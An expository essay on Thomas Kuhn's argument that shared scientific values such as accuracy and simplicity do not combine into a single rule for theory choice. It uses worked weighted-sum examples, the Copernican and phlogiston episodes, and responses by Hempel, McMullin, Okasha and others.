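# Kuhn on theory choice, and whether scientific values can be written as one objective function

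## The problem of choosing between theories, and what an objective function is

Theory choice is the problem of deciding which of several rival scientific theories is best, given the evidence available at the time. Astronomers had to choose between Ptolemy's earth-centred system and Copernicus's sun-centred one, and chemists between Lavoisier's explanation of burning by oxygen and an older one by phlogiston, a substance that burning bodies supposedly give off. Thomas Kuhn (1922–1996), an American physicist who turned to the history of science, argued that scientists bring shared values such as accuracy and simplicity to these choices, but that the values do not form a rule that dictates which theory to choose. The argument began with his book *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), one of the most cited academic books of all time, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's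 *Thomas Kuhn*.

Kuhn's claim matters to anyone who wants to evaluate science with a single number. A funding body that ranks proposals by total score needs a formula for the total, and a company that trains an AI system to do research needs one to reward it for good work. Such a formula is called an objective function. If scientists share no formula, whoever writes one is deciding something that scientists left open.

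### The ideal of a rule

Hempel's *Scientific Rationality* clearly states the view Kuhn opposed. Carl Hempel was a philosopher of the school he calls analytic empiricism, which grew out of logical positivism and hoped to do for science roughly what formal logic does for argument. Logic supplies a standard for checking reasoning, rather than a description of how people think, and two people who check the same proof against it get the same result. For science, the standard would be a set of general rules that determine, from the test results and other information available, which of two theories has the higher probability or "rational credibility". Two scientists with the same evidence would then have to reach the same verdict, and if they did not, one of them would have made a mistake.

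Rudolf Carnap made the best-known attempt to build such a rule, and spent most of his time on it from 1942 until his death in 1970. In *On Inductive Logic* (1945), he treats the support that evidence gives a hypothesis as a weaker form of logical implication. Evidence *e* implies hypothesis *h* if *h* is true in every possible case in which *e* is true. If *h* is true in three quarters of those cases, then the degree of confirmation, written c(*h*, *e*), is 3/4. To calculate that fraction, someone has to decide how much weight to give each possible case.

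The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* uses an example with four objects and one property, which can be pictured as four balls, each blue or not blue. There are sixteen possible arrangements. Carnap's favoured measure, c\*, assigns a probability of 1/5 to each possible number of blue balls, from zero to four, and divides it equally among the arrangements with that number. The one arrangement with four blue balls therefore gets 1/5, while each of the four arrangements with three blue balls gets 1/20, and each of the six with two gets 1/30.

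If the first two balls turn out to be blue, the arrangements that agree with this have shares of 1/5, 1/20, 1/20 and 1/30, which add up to 1/3. Those in which the third ball is also blue add up to 1/5 + 1/20 = 1/4. So the probability that the third ball is blue is 1/4 divided by 1/3, or 3/4. If we had instead given all sixteen arrangements the same share, which sounds at least as fair, the probability would have stayed at 1/2 however many blue balls anyone had seen, so a person who reasoned that way would never learn anything from experience.

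Carnap ruled out the equal split for this sort of reason, but he could not narrow the choice to a single measure. By 1952 he had described an infinite range of measures that all adjust probabilities in light of observation but differ in how quickly the observed frequency comes to dominate. He never held that c\* was the only adequate one. The results also depend on the language used to describe the world, so people with the same evidence will reach the same conclusion only if they have already agreed on a language and a measure.

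Carnap's system can also give a universal law probability zero in a world with infinitely many objects. The philosopher Hilary Putnam proved in 1963 that for any confirmation function of a broad computable kind, including c\*, there is some computable hypothesis whose probability never converges to 1, even if every observation agrees with it. Carnap worked only with observable properties. Hempel admired the system as a way to compare hypotheses but noted that it did not extend to complex theories, so it could not be used to choose between Newton's mechanics and Einstein's.

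### What Kuhn argued in 1962

Kuhn approached theory choice through the history of science. He defined paradigms as achievements that everyone in a field recognises and that "for a time provide model problems and solutions" for its practitioners. Newton's *Principia* is one of his examples. He called most research normal science, in which scientists solve puzzles that arise within the paradigm and take the paradigm itself for granted, much as a chess player tries out moves without testing the rules of chess. If scientists fail for long enough to solve an important puzzle, the field falls into crisis and people begin to propose alternatives. Kuhn called it a scientific revolution when a new paradigm replaces, wholly or in part, an older one with which it is incompatible.

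Kuhn's most disputed idea was that paradigms on either side of a revolution are incommensurable. The word comes from geometry, where it describes two lengths with no common unit, such as the side and diagonal of a square. Kuhn used it to mean several things.

Supporters of rival theories disagree about which problems a theory has to solve. Many seventeenth-century physicists held that bodies act on each other only by contact, and plenty of people rejected Newton's gravity because it was a pull across empty space with no mechanism behind it. Nobody found a mechanism, but physicists could not do without the theory, and by the middle of the eighteenth century almost everyone had accepted attraction as a basic property of matter. Physicists then set aside the question of what causes gravity until Einstein answered it. Similarly, in chemistry, the phlogiston theory explained why metals resemble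 one another and Lavoisier's theory did not, but for much of the nineteenth century chemists did not hold it against a theory that it left the qualities of compounds unexplained. Kuhn thought that the standards in these episodes had changed along with the paradigm, without rising or falling, and that there was no outside standard by which to judge the change.

Words also change their meaning. Textbooks present Newton's laws as a special case of Einstein's, valid when speeds are small compared with the speed of light. Kuhn replied that the equations derived this way only look like Newton's, because the "mass" in them is still Einstein's mass, which can turn into energy, unlike Newton's. Finally, he wrote that supporters of rival paradigms "practice their trades in different worlds", one seeing a pendulum where the other sees a stone falling slowly on a string. He admitted that he could not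 explain this idea further, and the rest of the argument about scoring theories doesn't depend on it.

Kuhn wrote that if scientists had one list of problems, one world to work in and one set of standards, they might settle a contest between paradigms more or less routinely, by something like counting the problems that each had solved. That count would be a very simple objective function. He thought these conditions never hold completely. No paradigm solves all its problems and no two leave the same ones unsolved, so scientists have to ask which problems are more important to have solved, and they can't answer that by counting.

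The history shows that some standards changed, but it hardly shows that all of them did. Kuhn did not think they all had, and he called the disagreement between schools "as significant as it is incomplete". Accuracy in particular seems to have remained a shared standard. Kepler's astronomical tables were more accurate than any computed from Ptolemy's theory, and Kuhn counts this as a major reason why astronomers accepted Copernicus's theory.

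Kuhn insisted that scientists' reasons for choosing a theory never amount to proof. Joseph Priestley, one of the discoverers of oxygen, believed in phlogiston until he died, and Kuhn would not call this a breach of scientific standards. He wrote that in a revolution there is "no standard higher than the assent of the relevant community". Critics took this to mean that scientists choose their theories for no good reason.

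Kuhn replied more soberly in a 1969 postscript. In a mathematical proof, the parties agree on premises and rules at the start, so they can settle a disagreement by retracing the steps until one of them finds an error. In a debate over theories, the parties dispute the premises themselves. They still have good reasons, including the usual ones of accuracy, simplicity and fruitfulness (the power of a theory to lead to new findings). But two scientists who accept all of these criteria can differ over which theory is more fruitful, or over how much weight to give fruitfulness relative to scope, without either being wrong. Kuhn therefore says there is "no neutral algorithm for theory-choice", where an algorithm is a rule that takes the theories' standing on each criterion and returns one overall ranking.

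In the 1962 text, the obstacle was that the criteria changed from one paradigm to the next, whereas in the postscript everyone may have the same criteria and still lack a way to combine them. As Okasha (2011) points out in *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, Kuhn meant that there are a great many acceptable algorithms, each balancing the criteria differently, and that nothing singles out one of them as correct. His slogan is easy to misread as saying that no acceptable algorithm exists.

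### Objective functions, weights and dominance

An objective function gives each option one number. The best option is the one with the smallest number if the function is a loss, or the largest if it is a reward, a term used especially when the function trains or steers a learner. The two are interchangeable, since putting a minus sign in front of a loss makes it a reward.

Hempel's example of an engineer testing ball bearings suits this treatment. The engineer tests a random sample from a large batch and must either release the batch or hold it back. Suppose that scrapping a good batch costs the firm $1,000 and shipping a bad one costs $9,000. If *p* is the probability that the batch is bad, shipping has an expected loss of 9,000*p* and scrapping has an expected loss of 1,000(1 − *p*). The engineer should scrap the batch once *p* is above 10 percent. Any two engineers with the same test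 results and the same costs will agree on this. The method works because the firm has one goal and both kinds of mistake cost money, so nobody has to decide separately how to weigh one kind against the other.

Hempel adds that a way of proceeding is rational or irrational only relative to a goal. Jumping off a bridge fully clothed makes sense if the goal is to rescue a swimmer, but not if it is to cross the river. He describes the goal of science as a system of beliefs that becomes more accurate, more comprehensive and simpler over time. Accuracy, comprehensiveness and simplicity are separate goals, with no common unit for measuring them.

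The usual way to make one number out of several criteria is to attach a weight to each, meaning how much it counts against the others in the overall verdict, and then add up. With two criteria, accuracy and simplicity, and a weight *w* on accuracy between 0 and 1, the total for a theory *T* is

V(*T*) = *w* × accuracy(*T*) + (1 − *w*) × simplicity(*T*).

The table shows scores for three imaginary theories, and we assume for now that everyone agrees on these scores. The last three columns give each theory's total for three choices of *w*.

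| Theory | Accuracy | Simplicity | Total, *w* = 0.3 | Total, *w* = 0.6 | Total, *w* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.48 | 0.66 | 0.78 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.58 |

Theory B is both more accurate and simpler than theory C, so B has the higher total whatever the weight, which rules C out. In general, one theory dominates another if it is better on at least one criterion and at least as good on all the rest, and scientists can then rank the two without agreeing on weights. Okasha thinks Kuhn would have accepted a similar minimal standard, that no rational scientist could use an algorithm that preferred a theory to a rival with higher scores on every criterion.

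Between A and B there is no dominance. A is ahead by 0.2 on accuracy and behind by 0.5 on simplicity, so A has the higher total only if

0.2*w* > 0.5(1 − *w*), which is to say *w* > 5/7, or about 0.71.

A wins only for someone who thinks a point of accuracy is worth more than two and a half points of simplicity. A scientist who sets *w* at 0.8 will choose A, and a colleague who sets it at 0.6 will choose B. They have the same evidence and criteria, agree on all six scores, and have made no arithmetic mistakes. On Kuhn's view, neither is being unscientific.

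A defender of the old ideal has to say that at least one of them has the wrong weight. That requires one weight to be right, and it is not obvious what would make it right. It might be the weight that has led scientists to successful theories in the past, or it might follow from the laws of probability. It is also possible that no weight is right, and somebody would just have to choose one.

The example also relied on numerical scores that scientists may not be able to give. An astronomer can measure how far a planet is from its predicted place, so we can at least imagine a number for accuracy. It is much less clear what would make a theory's simplicity 0.8 and not 0.6, or whether scientists can say anything more than that B is simpler than A. If they can't, there are no simplicity scores to include in the sum V(*T*). Philosophers are still working on alternatives to the sum. Boyer-Kassem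 (2026), in *Theory choice with ordinal grading*, proposes that scientists give each theory a qualitative grade on each criterion. Whether science could have a single objective function therefore depends on whether there is a fact about the right weights and whether theories have numerical scores to which those weights can be applied.

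## Kuhn's five values and why they do not settle a choice

Kuhn gave his fullest account of theory choice in a 1973 lecture, published as *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice* (Kuhn, 1977). Critics had accused him of making theory choice "a matter of mob psychology", which he called a total misunderstanding. He agreed entirely with the traditional view that criteria such as accuracy play a vital role when scientists choose between an established theory and a new one, but he disagreed with it about how much the criteria can do.

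### The five values

Kuhn picks out five characteristics of a good theory. A theory is accurate if its consequences, within its own domain, agree qualitatively as well as numerically with the results of existing experiments and observations. It is consistent if it contradicts neither itself nor other accepted theories about related parts of nature. It has broad scope if its consequences reach far beyond the observations and laws that its author first set out to explain. It is simple if it brings order to phenomena that would otherwise seem isolated individually and confused as a group. It is fruitful if it leads scientists to new phenomena or to unnoticed relationships among known ones.

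A theory can be simple in this sense even if it is long and its mathematics is very hard, as long as it ties together things that used to look unrelated. This is why Kuhn calls simplicity closely related to scope. Fruitfulness, which he admits is a less standard item, is partly about the future. Pirozelli (2019), in *Thomas Kuhn's Theory of Rationality*, points out that Kuhn's scientists judge theories by the results they expect as well as those they already have. Scoring a new theory for fruitfulness would therefore mean evaluating a forecast.

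Kuhn did not mean the list to be complete, and he changed it himself. Pirozelli collects several other versions. One from 1970 has only simplicity, precision and agreement with the theories of other specialties, and one from 1993 lists accuracy and precision separately. These differences hardly matter for Kuhn's purposes, since he cared about the general way scientists choose, but they would matter for an objective function. Someone who gave equal weight to every item on the 1993 list would be counting exactness twice.

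Kuhn says scientists who choose between theories using these criteria face two difficulties. Each criterion is imprecise, so people can legitimately differ about how it applies to a particular case. The criteria also conflict, with one favouring the old theory and another the new one. He thought philosophers already knew about both difficulties, and he illustrated them briefly with cases from astronomy and chemistry.

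### Copernicus and Ptolemy

In Ptolemy's system, a planet moves on a small circle whose centre travels around the earth on a larger one. The small circle accounts for retrograde motion, in which a planet such as Mars seems to stop among the stars, go backwards for some weeks and then move forward again. In Copernicus's system, the backward motion is an illusion caused by the earth's movement. Norton (2021), in *Epistemic Virtues and Epistemic Values*, compares the earth to a wobbling platform. The planets seem to wobble in step because we watch them all from the same moving place. Ptolemy's followers had to treat the matching wobbles as a coincidence.

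Kuhn calls accuracy the most nearly decisive of the five criteria, but it did not decide between Copernicus's system and Ptolemy's. In Kuhn's view, Copernicus's system was no more accurate until Kepler drastically revised it, more than sixty years after Copernicus died. Norton thinks it was somewhat more accurate from the start because Copernicus had more recent observations, but adds that a Ptolemaic astronomer could have matched that accuracy by adjusting the old system. On either account, an astronomer in 1600 had little reason to switch systems for better predictions.

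Consistency clearly favoured Ptolemy. The physics of the time explained how stones fall, how water pumps work and why clouds move slowly across the sky, and these explanations all required a stationary earth at the centre. Copernicus claimed that the earth moves but had no alternative physics to explain these things.

Simplicity favoured Copernicus, but only if measured in a particular way. To explain the rough pattern of the planets' movements, such as retrograde motion or Venus staying near the sun, Copernicus needed one circle per planet and Ptolemy needed two. But calculating where a planet would be on a given night took about as much work in either system. Kuhn notes that astronomers did these calculations for a living, so the sense of simplicity that favoured Copernicus was not even the most natural one for them. This sense of simplicity was still vitally important to Kepler and Galileo.

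The table sets out Kuhn's verdicts for the period before Kepler's revision, with simplicity divided into its two senses.

| Criterion | System that did better |
|---|---|
| Accuracy of predicted positions | Neither |
| Consistency with accepted physics | Ptolemy |
| Simplicity, as labour of calculation | Neither |
| Simplicity, as circles needed for the rough pattern | Copernicus |

On these verdicts, an astronomer who thought of simplicity only as labour saved would find Ptolemy's system better than its rival on consistency and equal on everything else, and so would have no trade-off to make. A colleague who also cared about the number of circles would have to decide how much established physics to give up for a system with fewer of them. The two could agree on every fact in the table and use the same word, "simplicity", and still disagree about whether the choice involved a trade-off.

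The Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe proposed a third system, in which the other planets circle the sun while the sun circles a stationary earth. It explains the planets' wobbles as well as Copernicus's does, because the relative movements are the same, and it keeps the earth at rest, as the accepted physics required. Judged by the table alone, Brahe's system would have a good claim to dominate Copernicus's. But Kepler improved Copernicus's system, and Newton later supplied a physics in which the earth could move. An objective function fitted to the evidence of 1600 could easily have picked the wrong theory, for a reason unrelated to its weights.

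Kuhn draws a related lesson from Kepler, who made the sun-centred system more accurate only because he had reasons other than accuracy to work on it. If nobody had had such reasons, Copernicus's work might have been forgotten. A theory's accuracy at a given date therefore depends partly on how much effort people have already put into improving it. If scientists had all waited for the sun-centred system to become more accurate before working on it, that might never have happened.

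### Oxygen and phlogiston

Kuhn's chemical example shows that a conflict can arise within a single criterion. Everyone acknowledged that the oxygen theory accounted for the weights chemists measured in reactions, such as the weight a metal gains when it burns. The phlogiston theory had scarcely tried to do this. But the phlogiston theory could explain why metals are much more alike than their ores, which the oxygen theory could not. It held that a metal was an ore combined with phlogiston, so all metals shared an ingredient.

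Both of these count as accuracy for Kuhn, who includes qualitative agreement with experience. Each theory matched experience better in one area, so a chemist trying to choose the more accurate theory had to decide where accuracy mattered more. Kuhn says that chemists could and did differ about this without violating any criterion.

In the notation of the weighted sum, accuracy(*T*) is itself a total. If *u* is the importance of reaction weights compared with the likeness of metals, then

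accuracy(*T*) = *u* × fit to weights(*T*) + (1 − *u*) × fit to likenesses(*T*).

So two chemists who cared only about accuracy could still choose different theories, because they had different values of *u*. Modern chemists would say that measured weights obviously matter more than a vague resemblance among metals, but they learned their chemistry from the winning side. A chemist of the 1780s who had spent years studying the qualities of substances had some reason to disagree.

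The phlogiston case suggests that accuracy, like the other criteria, is open to dispute as part of an objective function. To calculate one figure for accuracy, somebody has to decide which observations to include and how much each of them counts.

### Why Kuhn calls them values

Kuhn concludes that the five criteria function "not as rules, which determine choice, but as values, which influence it". He had suggested this in the 1969 postscript, where he listed values among the four main things that members of a scientific community share. He said there that scientists vary little in their judgments of accuracy but a great deal in their judgments of simplicity and consistency. For example, Einstein found the early quantum theory so inconsistent that he thought normal research could not go on with it, while Niels Bohr expected physicists to resolve the inconsistency in time.

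Values outside science work the same way. Most people in a democracy value both free speech and public safety, and the two conflict when a speaker incites a riot. Judges have had to think hard about where to draw the line, but nobody concludes that free speech and safety have no bearing on the verdict. Kuhn also compares values to proverbs. "Look before you leap" and "he who hesitates is lost" are both sound advice, but neither indicates which one applies in a given situation.

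Kuhn argues that shared values influence a choice even when they don't dictate it. They determine what scientists must consider, what they may treat as relevant, and what colleagues can require them to report as the basis for their decision. If scientists added social usefulness to the list, some of their choices would look more like those of engineers, and if they dropped accuracy, they might no longer be doing science.

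Pirozelli points out that Kuhn saw accuracy, simplicity and the other values as the goals of science, not as means to some further goal. For Kuhn, doing science simply means pursuing them. If the values did serve a further goal, the right weights would be those that served it best. Without such a goal, Kuhn had no outside target for setting the weights, so it is not surprising that he thought they could vary.

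Kuhn traced the weights to the individual scientist. Some of the influences are professional: how long a person has worked in the field, how successful the work has been, and how much of it depends on ideas that the new theory would overturn. Others come from outside science. Kepler adopted Copernicus's system early partly because he was immersed in Neoplatonism, a philosophical tradition that looked for mathematical harmony in nature. Temperament matters too, since some people enjoy taking risks and others prefer a precise solution to a narrow problem over a grand theory.

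In Kuhn's account, a scientist's biography affects the weights *w* in the formula V(*T*). Schindler (2024), in *Convergence on the Kuhnian view of theory choice*, argues that it is a mistake to read Kuhn as saying that scientists add private criteria to the five public ones. For Kuhn, Neoplatonism led Copernicus to give simplicity a high weight, but it was not a sixth criterion for judging his theory. Kepler could therefore defend his choice entirely by appeal to values his opponents shared, even though an influence they did not share had led him to it.

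### Two objections that Kuhn answers

Kuhn imagines a critic who accepts that individuals start out with different algorithms but argues that these converge on the single objective one as the evidence grows. The critic's proof is that scientists end up agreeing. Kuhn replies that their agreement shows only that their different algorithms now give the same answer, which can happen without the algorithms becoming any more alike.

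The three imaginary theories of the earlier table show how. With the original scores, a scientist with *w* = 0.8 chose A and a colleague with *w* = 0.6 chose B. Now suppose that further research raises B's accuracy from 0.7 to 0.85. The new totals are:

| Weight on accuracy | Total for A | Total for B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.66 | 0.83 | B |
| 0.8 | 0.78 | 0.84 | B |
| 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.85 | A |

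The first two scientists now agree, although neither has changed their weights. The third, who cares about almost nothing except accuracy, still prefers A. Joseph Priestley might have remained loyal to phlogiston all his life for the same kind of reason, and more evidence could eventually have left him with no acceptable weighting that favored his theory.

Kuhn's reply shows that agreement is no evidence for a common algorithm, but it doesn't show that scientists' algorithms stay different. He thought they probably did, since communities that have come to agree on one theory will divide again over the next, but he said he would not argue the point there. His reply is still a problem for anyone who hopes to recover the objective function of science from its settled choices. In this example, any *w* up to about 0.9 is consistent with scientists choosing B, so we can infer very little about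 the weights from that choice.

Another objection relies on a distinction the philosopher Hans Reichenbach introduced in 1938 between the "context of discovery", how scientists actually come to develop a theory, and the "context of justification", a rational reconstruction of the case for it. Aufrecht (2010) explains that philosophers often said a historian may ask what in Einstein's life led him to relativity, while a philosopher looks only at the theory and asks whether it is justified. On this view, Kuhn's stories about Neoplatonism and temperament belong to discovery and have no bearing on whether a choice was good.

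Kuhn replied that the influences do not stop once someone has thought of the theory. People who share the discoverer's concerns are especially likely to be among its first supporters, so the same factors affect both how scientists invent a theory and how they judge it. He thought philosophers had missed this because they took their examples of justification from textbooks, which present the evidence for the winner and leave out the case for the loser. Textbooks also cite experiments that came too late to influence the choice, such as Foucault's pendulum, which visibly demonstrated the earth's rotation in 1851, when astronomers already accepted it.

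Reichenbach's defenders can answer that Kuhn is still only describing what scientists do. Someone might accept a theory because of a taste for Neoplatonism, and whether the evidence justifies the theory is a separate question. This is a fair point about the historical material, but it does not answer another of Kuhn's arguments. If a philosopher removes everything personal and keeps only the shared criteria, there is no verdict to justify in the Copernican case until somebody assigns weights to those criteria. A critic would have to show that the evidence or logic alone supplies the weights, and Kuhn thought that philosophers had made "no progress" on that problem.

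### Many algorithms or none

Okasha takes Kuhn's slogan to mean that there are many acceptable algorithms, rather than none. He cites the 1977 essay, in which Kuhn refers to "the algorithms of different individuals" and denies only that there is one algorithm of objective choice. The difference matters to anyone who wants to write an objective function. If there are many acceptable algorithms, a funding body can pick one, so long as it admits that it might reasonably have picked another. If there are none, any formula it writes will violate some minimal standard of rationality. Okasha then asks whether Kenneth Arrow's theorem about voting supports this more worrying conclusion.

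Pirozelli writes down what the acceptable algorithms have in common on Kuhn's view. Let *v*₁(*t*), …, *v*ₙ(*t*) be the scores of theory *t* on each value, each between 0 and 1, and let *f* be the function that combines them into an overall evaluation. The basic requirement is

∂*f*/∂*v*ᵢ > 0 for every value *v*ᵢ,

which means that a higher score on any one value, with the others unchanged, always makes the overall evaluation higher. A rational scientist then chooses the theory with the highest evaluation. This settles any case of dominance, and Pirozelli notes that it gives no guidance when one theory is better in some respects and worse in others.

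Many functions other than weighted sums also pass this test. For example, multiplying accuracy by simplicity, using the scores from the earlier table, gives 0.27 for A, 0.56 for B and 0.30 for C. This ranks C above A, whereas the weighted sum with *w* = 0.6 ranked A well above C. The rankings differ because a very low score on one criterion greatly reduces a product, while in a sum, high scores on other criteria can make up for it. So two scientists can disagree about the form of the function as well as its weights, and nothing in Kuhn's list of values favours one form over another.

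Okasha also argues that Kuhn's two difficulties reduce to one, because an ambiguous criterion can be split into several unambiguous ones. In the Copernican case, "simplicity" becomes economy of mathematics and ease of calculation, as in the table above, and it is clear how the theories compare on each. The remaining question is how to weight the two. Ambiguity therefore gives no independent reason to doubt that an algorithm exists, although Okasha grants that splitting criteria makes the weighting problem worse.

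Splitting a value into parts makes theories harder to rank, because a theory that is ahead on simplicity as a whole may be behind on one of its parts, and then it no longer dominates its rival. Splitting can't settle an open comparison, since a theory that is at least as good on every part is at least as good on the whole. It is also unclear where to stop splitting. Norton lists several things that people might mean when they call Copernicus's system superior: it needs fewer independent hypotheses, it places the centres of more motions in the sun, it explains the planets' coordinated movements by a single cause, and it runs a greater risk of refutation, because the motion of one planet fixes the earth's motion and the other planets must then fit it.

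Splitting also assumes that scientists can say what they mean by a criterion, which may often be false. Pirozelli stresses that in Kuhn's account scientists learn values from examples during their training, much as people learn to recognise good writing, and would probably struggle to put the structure of their judgments into words. If a physicist cannot list the senses of "simple" she relies on, the criterion cannot be split into them. Okasha is right that ambiguity is no obstacle in principle, but in practice someone would first have to get that list from scientists.

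Kuhn held that every individual choice between theories depends on a mixture of objective and subjective factors, and Sankey's *Realism and the Epistemic Objectivity of Science* describes his position in the same way. Calling theory choice "exceedingly difficult and subjective" is therefore about half right as a summary of his view, because it leaves out the shared values, which are the objective part. Kuhn also denied that he was reducing theory choice to taste.

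Kuhn describes the criteria as imprecise and says that they conflict. "Exceedingly difficult" is further from what he wrote, because a difficult problem can still have one right answer. Factoring a very large number is difficult in this way, and a faster computer might find the answer. In 1600, the criteria that everyone accepted allowed more than one answer to the choice between Ptolemy and Copernicus, and more computing power would not have ruled any of them out. Where the criteria happen not to conflict, the choice may be quite easy.

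### A case in which the weights made no difference

Schindler (2014), in *A Matter of Kuhnian Theory-Choice* (*Perspectives on Science*), looked for a case of this easy kind. He attributes three claims to Kuhn: rival theories tend to do well on different values; being ahead on one value, even accuracy, hardly ever justifies a choice; and the weights that individual scientists give the values therefore play a large part in the outcome. He then examined how physicists in the early 1970s came to accept the Glashow–Weinberg–Salam model, a single theory of electromagnetism and the weak force, which causes some kinds of radioactive decay.

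The model predicted weak neutral currents, interactions in which no electric charge passes between the particles, as when a neutrino bounces off another particle. Experimenters at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, reported seeing them in 1973. A group at Fermilab in the United States found the effect, then failed to find it, then found it again. Schindler reviews the experimental evidence of the time and concludes that it was not compelling. He argues that physicists chose the model because it had more of the virtues than any competitor. Those who cared most about simplicity and those who cared most about scope preferred the same model, so the different weights they gave to these virtues did not affect the choice.

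The case supports part of what Kuhn said. If Schindler has the history right, accuracy alone did not settle the matter, and physicists relied on the other values just as Kuhn described. The case also shows that the values do not always conflict, but Kuhn had said only that they repeatedly do. It is consistent with the thesis that there are many acceptable algorithms, since all of them would give the same answer when one theory is better on every value. We can't judge how common such cases are from a single episode, especially one that a philosopher chose because it fits the pattern.

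In his 2024 paper, Schindler suggests that in some of the most famous choices in science, one theory was better than its rival in every respect. His examples are Newton's physics, which he says was surely better than Descartes's, and Darwin's theory of evolution, which he compares with creationism. This goes too far. Newton's physics lacked a mechanism for gravity, which was a disadvantage against Descartes's, in which bodies moved each other only by contact. Darwin's theory needed a very old earth, and Lord Kelvin calculated from the rate at which the earth loses heat that it was much too young. Separate creation needed less time, so it was more consistent with the physics of the day. Most biologists came to think this advantage was tiny compared with everything in Darwin's favour, but that is a judgment about how much weight each value should get.

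## Whether choice by values is subjective

On Kuhn's account, two astronomers can have the same evidence, accept the same criteria and still choose different theories. This raises the suspicion that they are not choosing for good reasons, and several philosophers accused Kuhn of making science subjective. Imre Lakatos, a Hungarian-born philosopher of science, made the remark about mob psychology in 1970. Israel Scheffler had already complained in *Science and Subjectivity* (1967) that Kuhn left the adoption of theories to intuition and persuasion, and Dudley Shapere objected that Kuhn's scientists could have no good reasons for adopting a new paradigm.

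The charge of subjectivity also affects anyone who writes an objective function. If the weights are a matter of taste, a funding body that chooses them only records what its members like, and critics have no grounds for saying it chose badly.

### Taste and judgment

Kuhn replied that his critics had confused two meanings of "subjective". The word can mean varying from person to person, and Kuhn admitted that the weighting of values is subjective in that sense. It can also describe matters of taste, which nobody can usefully discuss. Sankey quotes Kuhn as saying that critics who meant it in this second sense had "seriously mistaken my position".

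Kuhn thought that choosing a theory was a judgment others could dispute, not a report of taste. Someone who says she enjoyed her dinner is reporting a taste, and unless she is lying there is nothing to argue about. If she says the fish was undercooked, the other people at the table can disagree and point to the fish. Similarly, if a physicist prefers a theory for its simplicity, colleagues can ask in what sense it is simple and how much accuracy it gives up, and they won't take the physicist seriously without an answer.

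Kuhn had earlier written, in *The Copernican Revolution* (1957), that the first astronomers to choose between Copernicus and Ptolemy could do so only as "a matter of taste". The philosopher Ernan McMullin argues in *Rationality and Paradigm Change in Science* that this was a mistake. Venus and Mercury always appear close to the sun. Ptolemy had to stipulate that the centres of their small circles stay on the line from the earth to the sun, and his only reason was that this gave the right positions. In Copernicus's system, the two planets orbit inside the earth's orbit, so they have to appear close to the sun. Copernicus therefore offered a cause where Ptolemy had none, and an opponent could discuss whether it was a good one. The example supports Kuhn's later view over his earlier one.

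People can discuss a choice at length without getting closer to the truth. Astrologers argue about horoscopes, appeal to shared principles and disagree about how much weight to give a planet. By Kuhn's test, they are making judgments because their choices are open to discussion, even though their forecasts are worthless. Sankey says that Kuhn secured only a minimal kind of objectivity. Scientists who appeal to a theory's accuracy are appealing to something outside their own minds, because accuracy does not depend on how anyone feels about the theory. But Kuhn never explained why theories with more of his five values should be closer to the truth.

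### Whether the values serve a goal

Hempel defended Kuhn against the charge of irrationalism. He argued that a critic would have to name a recognised standard of rationality that Kuhn had rejected, and he knew of none. Hempel proposed that scientists should accept only statements that have passed tests, should not accept a set of statements they know to be contradictory, and should accept whatever follows logically from what they already accept. These standards are modest enough that astronomers could meet all of them and still disagree about Copernicus.

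Hempel doubted that theory choice, as Kuhn described it, was rational. Kuhn had called scientific behaviour, taken as a whole, "the best example we have of rationality". For Hempel, behaviour is rational only if it comes from reasoning about how to reach a goal. Kuhn's scientists rely largely on a sense of quality absorbed in training, which may work very well without being a product of reasoning, as an animal's camouflage does. Hempel called scientists' choices "arational", meaning neither rational nor irrational, to the extent that they are made in this way. He allowed that a person can rationally follow a rule without knowing the reason for it, provided that somebody once worked the rule out by reasoning.

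Hempel treats accuracy, scope and simplicity as goals in themselves. If they are, it is rational almost by definition to prefer a theory that has more of them. But any list of goals could be defended in a similar way. Hempel imagines people who want beliefs that make them feel secure. Given that goal, it would be rational for them to ignore the disturbing consequences of what they believe and to do without experiments.

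In a 1983 paper that McMullin discusses, Kuhn answered that such people would not be doing science. We learn the word "science" together with words such as "art", "medicine" and "philosophy", and we tell these activities apart partly by what they pursue. Kuhn thought nobody could justify the norms of theory choice further than this. The idea that the values themselves state the aim of science still has defenders. *Theoretical Virtues, Truth and the Epistemic Aim of Scientific Theorizing* argues that even people who think science aims at truth should accept it.

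A definition of science can exclude people who choose theories for comfort, but it can't determine how much weight each criterion should get. Priestley and Lavoisier were both doing science, and as far as McMullin can tell, they judged theories by the same sorts of criteria, though perhaps with different weights. The definition also doesn't give anyone a reason to prefer science to the activities it excludes.

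McMullin thought Kuhn had given up too early. He asked what each value is for, and concluded that predictive accuracy and explanatory power are ends, which people want from science for their own sake. Consistency is a means, since nobody takes up science to be consistent. Others, such as fertility (much the same as Kuhn's fruitfulness), unifying power and the absence of ad hoc assumptions, are marks of a good theory, which scientists prize because theories that have them tend to predict and explain well.

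McMullin gives two ways to defend one of these marks if a scientist doubts it. One can look at its track record, or explain why a theory with that feature should be expected to do better, as Kepler and Boyle did when they recommended such criteria. Kuhn had worried that justifying the values would require solving the problem of induction, which is how past experience can justify beliefs about unobserved cases. McMullin replies that scientists need good evidence that a criterion works, but shouldn't be expected to prove it.

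He also thinks that people learned something about the world from these ends. Medieval astronomers could predict the planets' positions with Ptolemy's circles or explain the heavens with Aristotle's physics, but the two systems contradicted each other, and some philosophers concluded that there were two kinds of astronomy. People did not learn until the seventeenth century that one theory could do both jobs, and the world might have been one in which no theory could.

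If McMullin is right, some of the weights have correct values. Suppose simplicity matters only as a sign of future accuracy. Then historians could in principle collect many past choices between theories, score the rivals as they stood at the time, and look for the weights that would have picked the theories that later proved accurate. An objective function with those weights would be better than its competitors for a reason that doesn't depend on taste.

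McMullin did not try to do this, and it would be very hard. Historians would have to agree on the scores and on which episodes to include. They would also know little about how accurate the losing theories might have become, because scientists stopped working on them. Since McMullin gives science two aims, prediction and explanation, even a perfect record would not show how much prediction to give up for a better explanation.

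Sankey makes a similar proposal in terms of truth. He says a criterion gives "robust objectivity" if using it in fact leads reliably to true theories. He argues that the usual criteria do this, because it would be a miracle if a theory met many of them to a high degree and was still completely mistaken. A sceptic can object that this is itself an inference to the best explanation, so it relies on one of the criteria it is meant to support. Even if the argument works, it concerns theories that do well on most criteria at once, so it doesn't help when the criteria conflict, as they did over Copernicus in 1600.

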